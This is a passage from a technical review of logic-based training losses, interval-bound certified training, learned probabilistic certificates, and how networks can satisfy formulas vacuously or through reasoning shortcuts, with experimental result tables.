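where $y_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and the sum includes $c$ itself. At $p = 1$ this is exactly the cross-entropy. At $p = 5$ it is the cross-entropy of the logits multiplied by five, divided by five. Minimising it at inputs found by PGD is therefore very close to standard adversarial training, which the baseline didn't receive. The 46.0% may show only that adversarial training with a familiar loss works better than with DL2 or a fuzzy logic. That would fit the aim of QLL, which is to build logical losses from operations that machine learning already uses. The clothing and footwear result is stronger evidence for the logic, because cross-entropy over all ten classes doesn't express that rule.

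Shared authorship is another reason for caution. Capucci and Komendantskaya worked on both these experiments and the theory of QLL that Capucci and colleagues published in the same month. The group has released its code and data, and Marabou's result for a finished network doesn't depend on which logic trained it. But the experimenters chose the tasks, the radii and the rule for balancing the losses, so a replication by researchers with no stake in QLL would be valuable. The experimenters themselves say that the experiments are purely demonstrative and don't reflect real applications, because the models and data sets are small and the constraints are simple.

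### What could explain the differences

Flinkow and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for QLL's results. QLL's values range over all real numbers, like STL's but unlike those of DL2 and the fuzzy logics. Its gradient doesn't vanish once a formula is true. Its "and" is smooth, gives a gradient to every part it joins and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows.

The threshold rule gives the cleanest evidence because it has no "and", so the smoothness of the connectives plays no part. For a threshold $\delta$ and a logit $y$, STL and QLL minimise $\delta - y$, while DL2 minimises $\max(\delta - y, 0)$. This change accounts for the difference between 93.4% and 24.2% on MNIST. However, cutting the loss off at 0 both changes its range and removes its gradient when $y > \delta$, so the result doesn't show which of these effects is responsible. Training on $\ln(1 + e^{\delta - y})$ would help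 separate them, since this loss is never negative but always has a gradient.

The rule about the largest logit comes close to providing that test. QLL's sum includes the comparison of $c$ with itself, which contributes $e^0 = 1$, so the loss is always positive, even when the formula holds. DL2's loss also has no negative values, yet QLL's proved rate was much higher. STL's version leaves out the self-comparison and can take negative values, but its proved rate was zero. The range of values therefore can't explain the differences on this rule. It is still plausible that QLL did better than DL2 because its loss has a gradient even after the formula is satisfied.

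Such a gradient isn't enough, though. STL has one too, but it did no better than DL2 on the clothing and footwear rule and did worse on the MNIST rule about the largest logit.

Flinkow and colleagues take the weak results of the fuzzy logics as confirmation that shadow-lifting matters. But product logic is shadow-lifting, and its proved rate on MNIST was 0%, the same as Gödel's. For the rule against opposite faces, the networks trained with Gödel's and Łukasiewicz's logics match the baseline in accuracy and in every verification figure, which suggests that their logical losses provided no usable gradient and never changed the weights. If so, these results can hardly be used to compare the connectives.

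The results for different values of $p$ suggest that smoothness matters little once a usable gradient exists. At $p = 10$, if one of two comparisons is worse than the other by 0.5, it receives more than 99% of the gradient, so the connective behaves almost like the plain maximum. Yet the proved rate on the clothing and footwear rule was 88.0%. Closeness to the maximum doesn't explain the results either, since $p = 1$ is the furthest from it and had the highest average.

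The difference between STL and QLL remains to be explained. Flinkow and colleagues show that STL's gradient often points in a different direction from that of the maximum, which fits the earlier observation that this connective can fall when one of its parts improves. But STL also approaches the maximum as $\nu$ grows, and its proved rate on the clothing and footwear rule stayed between 25.8% and 28.4% for values of $\nu$ from 1 to 10. Flinkow and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their work is that they cannot adequately explain QLL's behaviour. Training on the plain maximum of the signed violations would be informative because this maximum has the same range and keeps a gradient after satisfaction, but is neither smooth nor shadow-lifting.

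## When does a low loss amount to a proof?

The networks in those experiments were trained on the logical loss at an input that PGD found, and this loss can be far below the highest loss in the box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an 8 for which 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts found no violation. An exhaustive search of the same box found an altered copy that the network classifies as a 2.

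Certified training approaches the worst case from the other side. It computes an upper bound $\bar L$ on the loss over the whole box $B$ and trains the network to lower that bound:

$$L(x_{\text{PGD}}) \;\le\; \max_{x \in B} L(x) \;\le\; \bar L(B).$$

If the upper bound on the loss is low enough, the specification holds at every input in the box, and running a verifier is unnecessary. For cross-entropy, any bound below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ is low enough, because the correct class then has a softmax probability above one half throughout the box and therefore the largest logit.

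### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, it describes the input intervals by their midpoints $\mu$ and radii $r$. The output intervals have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the two ends of the result.

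Take a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and the violation $a - c$ as its output:

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.7, \qquad a - c = \max(0, z_2) - \max(0, z_1).$$

At the input (0.6, 0.2), $z_1$ is 0.4 and $z_2$ is 0.1, so c leads by 0.3. IBP gives these intervals for two boxes around that input:

| | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
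| $z_2$ | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| $\max(0, z_1)$ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| $\max(0, z_2)$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| $a - c$ | −0.5 to −0.1 | −0.6 to 0.1 |
| True maximum of $a - c$ | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The smaller box has a proof because IBP's upper bound on $a - c$ is below 0. In the larger box, $a - c$ is still negative everywhere, but the bound of 0.1 is too weak to show it. The bound is weak because IBP combines the highest $z_2$ with the lowest $z_1$, although the first needs a large $x_1$ and the second a small one. The share of images that IBP certifies is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust, as *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) points out.

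The expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is an extreme case. It is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 each term lies between 0 and 1, so IBP bounds the difference between −1 and 1. If both terms are multiplied by a weight $w$, the function is still 0, but the interval runs from $-|w|$ to $|w|$. Training on the upper bound shrinks $|w|$, which tightens the bound without changing the function. Gowal and colleagues found that real networks adapt this way during training, so a bound that is nearly useless on an ordinary network can become tight on one trained with it.

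Subtracting the logits before bounding them also tightens the bounds. If $a = h$ and $c = h + 0.1$, with $h$ between 0 and 1, separate intervals would allow $a$ to exceed $c by as much as 0.9, while subtracting first gives $a - c = -0.1$ exactly. The whole calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, which is fast enough to run at every training step.

### From DiffAI to mixed losses

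Mirman and colleagues trained networks on bounds of this kind in 2018 with DiffAI, which propagates boxes and more elaborate geometric shapes through the network. Gowal and colleagues showed later that year that plain boxes could beat more sophisticated bounds if training introduced them gradually. Their loss is

$$\kappa \, L_{\text{data}} + (1 - \kappa) \, \bar L,$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is the cross-entropy at the original image. Training starts with $\kappa = 1$ and a box of size zero, then slowly lowers $\kappa$ to 0.5 and enlarges the box. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, certified accuracy (the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly throughout the box) rose from 80.7% for the best earlier single network to 92.0%. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, it rose from 21.8% to 32.0%.

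IBP is still at the core of all the leading methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), but most of them now mix it with adversarial search. SABR, from 2023, uses PGD to find a bad input and runs IBP only on a small box near it. MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the loss at the PGD input and the IBP bound:

$$(1 - \alpha) \, L(x_{\text{PGD}}) + \alpha \, \bar L(B).$$

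These mixtures penalise the network less for the looseness of the bound, but their values are no longer upper bounds on the worst loss. A low SABR loss guarantees nothing about the part of the box that SABR left out. For MTL-IBP, a much stricter threshold would still give a proof. Neither term can be negative, so an average below $\alpha \ln 2$ implies that $\bar L$ is below $\ln 2$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, that threshold is about 0.007. In practice, researchers get the proof by running a verifier after training.

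Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used an automated search over settings to compare the main methods, because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, added CC-Dist, which uses a mixed loss and also trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. For each of the first four methods, Kaulen and colleagues list two settings, and the cell uses the one with the higher certified accuracy.

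| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.5% / 94.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.9% / 93.3% | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 98.8% / 93.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.7% / 93.7% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
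| CC-Dist | – | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |

(CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses IBP for the inner layers and a tighter linear bound for the output.)

The mixed losses clearly help at small radii but not at 8/255, where plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy in its column, only about three percentage points above the 2018 result. Some of the apparent progress elsewhere came from better tuning. The automated search raised the best certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 57.1% to 60.9% without changing the method. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at 8/255, where networks built so that their outputs can't change quickly do better.

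The figures in the first four rows are also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings on the test set. When they chose them on separate CIFAR-10 images instead, the results were almost always worse.

Even so, the results in the MNIST column compare well with those for Quantitative Linear Logic, where the verifier proved robustness for 46.0% of images at a radius of only 0.2. The comparison isn't controlled, because the certified networks were larger and their verifier had five minutes per image instead of 30 seconds. But an engineer who needs proofs of plain robustness has good reason to try certified training first.

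The price is ordinary accuracy. De Palma compared CC-Dist networks with the adversarially trained networks they imitate, using the first 500 test images for the certified figures:

| CIFAR-10 radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Survives attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
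| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, certified training lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points. A likely reason is that, under the formula $r' = |W|\,r$, every large weight widens the intervals, including weights whose effects would cancel in the real network. Training on the bound therefore discourages weights that the network needs to tell classes apart. The adversarially trained networks may well be robust on many of the images where the attack fails, but the verifier could almost never prove it.

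### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Training with a tighter bound can give worse results, which is unexpected if looseness causes the damage. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several bounds and measured the share of images each one could certify at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. IBP, the loosest, certified 86.8%. The slightly tighter hBox certified 83.7%, and CROWN, the tightest tested, certified only 70.2%.

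hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. With the weights that give the best possible IBP result, hBox would do at least as well, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox than with IBP. Gradient descent must therefore be finding worse weights when it trains with hBox.

Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons: the tighter bounds can jump when the weights change slightly, or respond to the weights in a complicated, nonlinear way. For example, suppose a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from −1 to $u$. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with the line 0 if $u \le 1$ and the line $z$ if $u > 1$. When $u$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower limit on the ReLU's output drops from 0 to −1. The gradient on one side of this jump contains no information about the other side. IBP's limits change continuously with the weights, so gradient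 descent can follow them.

Later work tries to keep the tight bounds and fix the optimisation. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) does so by smoothing the loss. Verifiers use tight bounds without this problem because the weights are fixed when they run.

### Bounding other specifications

Gowal and colleagues formulate IBP training for any linear condition on the outputs, $c^\top z + d \le 0$, where $z$ contains the logits. Robustness is a set of such conditions, one for each incorrect class. Extending the method to "and" and "or" takes little new mathematics, because if an operation never decreases when its inputs increase, applying it to upper bounds on the inputs gives an upper bound on the output. The maximum and minimum have this property, as do DL2's sum and product of non-negative losses and the smooth maximum of Quantitative Linear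 Logic.

When "and" is represented by the maximum, combining the bounds adds no looseness, because the worst value of $\max(v_1, v_2)$ over a box is the larger of the two worst values. When "or" is represented by the minimum, combining the bounds can add looseness. For example, the formula "$x \le 0$ or $x \ge 0$" is always true for $x$ between −1 and 1. Its parts have violations $x$ and $-x$, each of which can reach 1, so the combined bound is $\min(1, 1) = 1$, which doesn't prove the formula. A program would have to split the box at 0 and bound each half separately.

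The connective of Varnai and Dimarogonas doesn't fit this scheme because its value can fall when one part improves. Combining the worst values of the parts therefore may not give the worst value of the whole, although the sign is still right.

A single example with zero loss proves a "there is" formula, so ordinary search is enough. For a formula such as "every position has a safe steering angle", one could train a network to propose an angle for each position and then bound the loss over all positions.

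Certified training has hardly used this freedom. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) applies certified training to what it calls semantic specifications, but again with a linear condition on the outputs. The comparisons by Kaulen and colleagues and by De Palma cover only plain robustness. The experiments with DL2, the fuzzy logics and Quantitative Linear Logic trained networks on richer formulas, but at inputs found by search.

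### Learned certificates

A bound over a box covers one decision. A controller makes thousands in a row, and intervals tend to widen with every step. A certificate function avoids this by reducing a claim about the whole future to inequalities about a single step. Three kinds are common:

- A Lyapunov function is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step taken away from the target. Under mild continuity conditions, this implies stability, meaning that the system settles at the target.
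- A barrier function is at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and no step can take it from 0 or below to a positive value. The system therefore never becomes unsafe.
- A supermartingale is a function whose average value after a random step is no higher than its value before. If it is also non-negative and at least 1 at every unsafe state, it bounds the probability of failure.

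The induction proving that the simulated car stays on the road resembles a barrier argument whose safe region people worked out by hand. For harder systems, researchers train a neural network to be the certificate function. This network only has to satisfy the certificate's inequalities and doesn't control the system.

Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, do this with supermartingales. Let $A$ be the set of unsafe states and $s'$ the random state that follows $s$. The function $V$ is never negative and must satisfy

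$$V(s) \ge 1 \;\text{ for } s \text{ in } A, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \le V(s) \;\text{ for } s \text{ outside } A.$$

Then $V(s)$ is at least the probability of ever reaching $A$ from $s$. To see why, let $p_t(s)$ be the probability of reaching $A$ within $t$ steps. For $t = 0$, this is 1 inside $A$ and 0 outside, so $V$ is at least as large everywhere. Now suppose $V \ge p_t$ at every state. From a state outside $A$, the system has to take one step and then reach $A$ within $t$ more, so

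$$p_{t+1}(s) = \mathbb{E}[p_t(s')] \le \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \le V(s).$$

Inside $A$, $p_{t+1}$ is 1 and $V$ is at least 1. By induction, $V \ge p_t$ for every $t$. As $t$ grows, $p_t$ rises to the probability of ever reaching $A$, so that probability is also at most $V$.

One of their test programs models a robot on a line. The robot starts at position 10 and at each step moves 2 back or 1 forward with equal probability. It stops safely below 0, and positions above 100 are hazardous. The function $V(x) = \phi^{\,x - 100}$, where $\phi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio, satisfies both conditions. $V$ exceeds 1 at positions above 100, and since $\phi^{-2} + \phi = 2$, its average after a step equals its value before the step. The robot therefore reaches the hazard with probability at most $\phi^{-90}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$.

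### Training, checking and adding counterexamples

Few systems have such a convenient formula, so Abate and colleagues search for $V$ in a loop. They draw sample states and train a small network on the loss

$$10 \operatorname*{avg}_{s \in A} \max(1 - V(s), 0) + 10^5 \operatorname*{avg}_{s \notin A} \max(\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s), 0) + \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{start}} V(s).$$

Apart from the weights, the first two terms are the DL2 losses of the two inequalities. The third term lowers $V$ at the starting states, because a valid but large $V$ gives a useless bound.

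The inequalities can hold at every sample and still fail elsewhere, so the constraint solver Z3 searches for any state that breaks one of them, or for a starting state where $V$ is at least some proposed bound $p$. If Z3 finds one, the program adds it to the samples and resumes training. If Z3 proves that none exists, $p$ is a valid bound on the probability of failure. A binary search selects a suitable $p$.

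Because of this check, training can use approximations. It can estimate $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ by simulating some next states instead of deriving the exact expression from the program's source code. It also replaces each ReLU inside $V$ with a smooth approximation. Neither approximation can produce a false proof, since Z3 checks the exact expression with the ReLUs restored. But the loop may fail to find a valid $V$.

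Abate and colleagues ran the method ten times on each of 17 small programs, which model robots and unreliable hardware. They compared it with an algebraic method that finds linear supermartingales. These are some of the resulting bounds on the probability of failure:

| Program | Linear | Neural, simulated steps | Neural, source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable program ("persist 2d") | none found | 0.103 | 0.118 |
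| Robot beside a cliff | 0.455 | 0.055 | 0.059 |
| Robot on a line | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| Hardware with varying faults ("faulty concave") | 0.182 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| Simple faulty loop | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.018 |

The neural method handled all four programs for which the linear method found no certificate. On six others the neural bounds were clearly lower, and on the seven simplest they were slightly higher. Between 80% and 100% of runs succeeded, except that the version using the source code failed on one program because its loss contained step functions. The linear method took less than half a second per program, but the experimenters had to supply extra facts about the reachable states by hand. The neural method took between about 6 seconds and 4 minutes.

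For the robot on a line, the neural bound is less than a third of the linear one but still about 17 orders of magnitude above $\phi^{-90}$, so a valid certificate can greatly overstate the risk. The certificate networks had at most four neurons, and the programs they certified contained no neural networks. If a program included a neural controller, the solver would have to handle the controller and the certificate network together. The bound also depends on the program's probabilities being right, so it would not apply to a real robot that slips forward more often than the modeled one.

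### Conditions for a certificate

A loss value is a certificate for a box of inputs if it is an upper bound on the loss at every input in the box, is computed for the final weights, and meets a threshold proved sufficient for that loss. A signed violation such as $a - c$ needs a bound below 0, a DL2 loss needs a bound of exactly 0, and cross-entropy needs a bound below $\ln 2$. Rounding errors can invalidate a proof with a small margin unless the program rounds every interval outwards. The loss used to train a neural supermartingale is never a certificate, however low it gets, because it is computed only on samples. The certificate for a supermartingale is the function $V$ together with the solver's proof.

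Training programs usually report an average over many images, and an average of upper bounds is more informative than an average of losses found by search. Suppose the average cross-entropy bound is 0.1. If more than $0.1 / 0.69 = 14.5\%$ of the images had bounds of $\ln 2$ or more, those images alone would push the average above 0.1. At least 85% of the images therefore have a proof. The average doesn't identify them, and it doesn't cover images outside the set. One can compute the IBP bound for a new image when it arrives, with two passes through the network. But a bound below $\ln 2$ shows only that the prediction is the same throughout the box, because nobody has checked the label yet.

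## How can a network satisfy the formula without doing what was meant?

A certificate proves that a network satisfies its formula, but the formula may permit behaviour that nobody wanted. When a trained network behaves badly, comparing its loss with that of the intended behaviour helps identify the cause. If the intended behaviour would have a lower loss, the optimisation failed, for example because the gradient vanished, and better training may fix it. If the two losses are equal, the formula and the data don't distinguish the bad behaviour from the intended one, so more training on them won't help. If the intended behaviour would have a higher loss, the formula specifies the wrong behaviour.

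If the network satisfies the formula, even a perfect verifier will report a proof, however badly the network behaves.

### Making the premise false

"If A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a network can satisfy it without ever making B true, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. Training with the Reichenbach implication, $1 - a + ab$, can lead to this result, where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, the implication has a truth value of 0.76, and training pushes $a$ down with strength $1 - b = 0.8$ and $b$ up with strength $a = 0.3$. If training could move the two values directly in tiny steps, $a^2 - (1-b)^2$ would stay constant, and $a$ would reach 0 when $b$ had risen only to 0.26. In general, such training makes A false if $a + b$ starts below 1 and makes B true if it starts above 1.

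Even in the second case, training lowers the value of the premise. In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, a network assigns 0.6 to "raven" and 0.5 to "black", and the rule is that all ravens are black. Training ends with "black" at 1 and "raven" at about 0.3. The value of "black" rises because the object is probably a raven, but the final value of "raven" implies that it probably isn't one.

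Lowering the premise is often the right correction, though. Most objects that aren't black aren't ravens either, so when a network labels an object a white raven, "raven" is more likely to be wrong than "white". Van Krieken and colleagues measured this on MNIST with labels for only 1% of the images. Their rules included "if x and y are both zeros, they show the same digit". Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy. The table compares several implications, with the other operators held fixed.

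| Implication | Share of the gradient on the conclusion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 100% | 90.5% |
| Product (matching) | 99% | 93.6% |
| Łukasiewicz | 50% | 96.0% |
| Reichenbach | 9% | 96.3% |
| Sigmoidal Reichenbach | 14% | 96.3% |

The Gödel implication has the same gradient for the conclusion as the Łukasiewicz implication but none for the premise. It did much worse, so removing the premise's gradient is a poor remedy. With the Reichenbach implication, 98% of the gradient on premises went in the right direction. That is not clearly better than chance, because most premises in this task are false; van Krieken and colleagues calculate that the figure would have to exceed 99%. For conclusions, 73% of the gradient went in the right direction, far above the 10% expected by chance.

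They propose reducing the gradient where the rule already holds. At $a = b = 0$ the Reichenbach implication is fully true, but its derivative with respect to $a$ is still $-1$, so training keeps pushing $a$ down, and most pairs of objects are near that corner. The sigmoidal version passes the truth value through an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. This did not change accuracy with the optimiser used for the table, but with plain gradient descent it reached 97.3%, the best result of any implication on this task. Combining the instances of a rule by root-mean-square error also removes the gradient at that corner.

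Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, give an example where satisfying a rule by making its premise less true is clearly wrong. They removed the labels from all images of 6s and added the rule that if the network classifies an image rotated by 180° as a 9, it must classify the original as a 6. With DL2, the network tended to satisfy this rule by no longer classifying rotated images as 9s, including rotated 6s, so it did not learn the missing class.

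Their remedy gives each part of an "or" its own weight. The loss of "not P or Q" becomes

$$\min_{0 \le \tau \le 1} \; \tau \, L(\neg P) + (1 - \tau) \, L(Q),$$

and training adjusts $\tau$ gradually along with the network, so different images can satisfy the rule in different ways. The network reached 98.8% accuracy, close to the result with all labels. However, once $\tau$ converges, the loss is just the smaller of the two violations, and nothing in it favours Q. The labelled 9s presumably tip the balance, because a network that recognises them will find it hard to reject a rotated 6.

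### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes vacuous satisfaction from reasoning shortcuts, in which the network satisfies every rule with the wrong concepts. The simplest example is the rule "y is A xor B", where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true. A network that swaps true and false for both A and B still predicts every label correctly, even though it gets every concept wrong. In the experiment with pairs of zeros and ones, 11 of 20 networks learned this shortcut.

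*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. Its main example is a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. The car can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still choose the right action every time. If engineers reuse the same concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might drive at pedestrians.

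If "pedestrian" in the formula refers to the network's own output, a proof of the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" is of little use, because a verifier can prove it for a network that never recognises a pedestrian.

To count the shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues assume that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. A network then amounts to a mapping from true concepts to predicted ones. The mapping is optimal if the rule gives the right label for every combination of concepts in the training data. One optimal mapping is correct, and the others are shortcuts. If the data contain every combination and the network can learn any mapping, it can send each combination to any other with the same label. The number of optimal mappings is therefore

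$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y},$$

where $n_y$ is the number of combinations with label $y$. The xor of two bits has two combinations per label, which gives $2^2 \cdot 2^2 = 16$ optimal mappings. The xor of three bits has $4^4 \cdot 4^4 = 65{,}536$, so complete data don't prevent shortcuts.

Extra conditions reduce the number of mappings that satisfy the formula. If the network must also be able to reconstruct each input from its concepts, different combinations of bits need different outputs, which leaves $4! \cdot 4! = 576$ mappings for three bits. Without the reconstruction requirement, labelling the concepts of one combination for each value of y would leave $4^3 \cdot 4^3 = 4{,}096$. If the same small network reads each bit separately, only the correct mapping remains, because flipping all three bits changes their xor. With two bits, flipping both leaves the xor unchanged, so this incorrect mapping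 is still possible.

Marconato and colleagues tested the three-bit case with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, keeping only runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Every run learned a shortcut when the network processed the bits together. For the sum of two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of runs learned a shortcut when one network processed both images together. No run learned a shortcut in either task when the network processed the bits or images separately. DeepProbLog's usual digit classifier processes the images separately, which helps explain its success at adding digits.

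### When the data are incomplete

A network that reads each concept separately can still learn the wrong concepts if the data omit too many combinations. In one test on adding digits, the training pairs of even digits were 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8, with a similar set for odd digits. A network that reads 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3 gets all the even-digit sums right. Marconato and colleagues count seven readings of each set that give the right sums, or 49 combinations across the two sets, but the equations they list have only six solutions per set, or 36 combinations.

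They measured the concepts with the F1 score, which is out of 100 and combines how many of the network's identifications are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The entropy penalty in the table encourages a network to use every digit about equally often.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
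| Labels for 4s and 9s | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy penalty | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any addition, the scores for the sums were 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1, so nobody could have detected the problem from the sums alone. Reconstruction fails because a network can swap the even and odd digits and still give each digit a different output.

The third row is a case of failed optimisation. Once the 4s and 9s have labels, the equations have only the correct solution, but training on the labels alone rarely found it. The learned concepts were therefore much worse than the unambiguous specification would suggest.

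A second rule can be as effective as labels. A network trained only on the sums of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3 can get all three right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, but it would give wrong products. When Marconato and colleagues trained on both sums and products, concept scores were above 98 for all three methods, compared with near 0 when they trained on sums alone.

On photographs of real traffic, DeepProbLog had to predict safe actions from 21 concepts, such as "red light" and "person". Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. With them, the concept score rose to 60.5 but the action score fell to 68.2. It still predicted the concepts for turning left poorly because many of their labels were wrong.

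### Benchmarks and later work

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks with known shortcuts. It can also generate test images that differ systematically from the training images. In its artificial driving task, DeepProbLog scored 80 for actions but only 49 for concepts. Under the rules for an ambulance in an emergency, its action score fell to 62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 82 to 72. Concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and feed them into a learned linear layer, scored at most 61 for concepts on each of three tasks, even though they received labels for some concepts.

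The suite includes a program, countrss, that counts shortcuts before any training. For the xor of three bits, it finds 24 mappings with complete data and 192 with a single training example. For "and" with complete data, it finds 6. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that xor is more ambiguous than "and", but that ranking depends on which mappings a network can learn. The program considers only mappings that a matrix of zeros and ones can express. The formula from Marconato and colleagues allows every mapping and gives $7^7 = 823{,}543$ for "and", more than for xor, because seven of the eight combinations share a label.

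Uncertainty-aware models leave the shortcut in place but aim to give the network low confidence in concepts that the data cannot determine. One way is to train several networks that fit the labels but disagree about the concepts as much as possible. An engineer can then use a small labelling budget on the concepts with the most disagreement. The 2025 work on the independence assumption showed that networks with independent outputs can't represent this kind of uncertainty.

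Marconato and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues' method spreads probability over all concepts that satisfy the rule, including the wrong ones. The objection is fair if the goal is correct concepts, but a network whose outputs reflect its uncertainty is still safer than one that assigns high probability to a wrong concept.

Research since then has focused on when shortcuts are possible. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) frames finding shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces them to symmetries, such as two concepts that can be swapped without breaking a rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an overview of the field, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of shortcuts. For example, labels alone can't bound the risk for the xor of two bits, because reading both bits as their opposites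 fits even unlimited data as well as reading them correctly.

### Degenerate solutions and competing goals

A network that gives the same output for every input satisfies both standard and Lipschitz robustness, and a verifier can prove this almost instantly. The prediction loss normally prevents this, but if the logical loss has too much weight, training can push the network toward constant output. The network whose accuracy fell to 18.7% in the 2024 comparison of logics may be an example.

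For the dice photographs, a network that never predicts any face satisfies the rule against predicting two opposite faces. The stricter rule, which requires exactly one face from each opposite pair, excludes that network but still allows one that predicts the same three faces for every photograph.

The prediction loss doesn't prevent every degenerate solution. One specification in the experiments by Flinkow and colleagues requires the logit of the right class to exceed a threshold. Adding 100 to all ten logits satisfies it for every class without changing the predictions or the cross-entropy. This loophole may partly explain why the proved rates for this specification were among the highest in the 2026 experiments. It doesn't show up in accuracy figures, but checking whether the logits of the wrong classes also exceed the threshold would reveal it.

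Rules can also conflict. If the boxes around two images with different labels overlap, no network can satisfy the robustness requirement for both. DL2 adds up the violations, so training may fully satisfy one requirement and violate the other, depending on their weights. Van Krieken and colleagues describe training with many formulas as multi-objective optimisation, which needs extensive tuning. A verifier that checks each rule separately catches this problem, but an average logical loss can hide it.

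Li and colleagues set the weight of the logical loss automatically. The weight is inversely proportional to the average violation, so it grows as the network comes closer to satisfying the rule. They describe this as a game that ideally ends where neither accuracy nor satisfaction can improve without harming the other. The method makes the compromise systematic, but people still have to judge whether it is acceptable.

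### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A network can provably satisfy a specification that leaves out part of what was meant. For example, one ACAS Xu property forbids advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching, but a network that advises a turn towards the intruder satisfies it. Similarly, a robustness proof for a box around an image covers changes of up to $\varepsilon$ to each pixel, but rotating the image by a few degrees can change some pixels by much more than that.

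Vacuity is the easiest of these faults to check automatically. To test a proof of "if A then B", an engineer can replace B with a statement that is always false and run the verifier again. If it still proves the formula, A never holds in the region and the original proof was vacuous. A network can't make a premise false if the premise concerns only its inputs, but a unit conversion error can leave no inputs that meet the premise, and then every property is provable. Counting how often A holds on realistic data is also useful, because a premise that holds at a single strange input would pass the first check.

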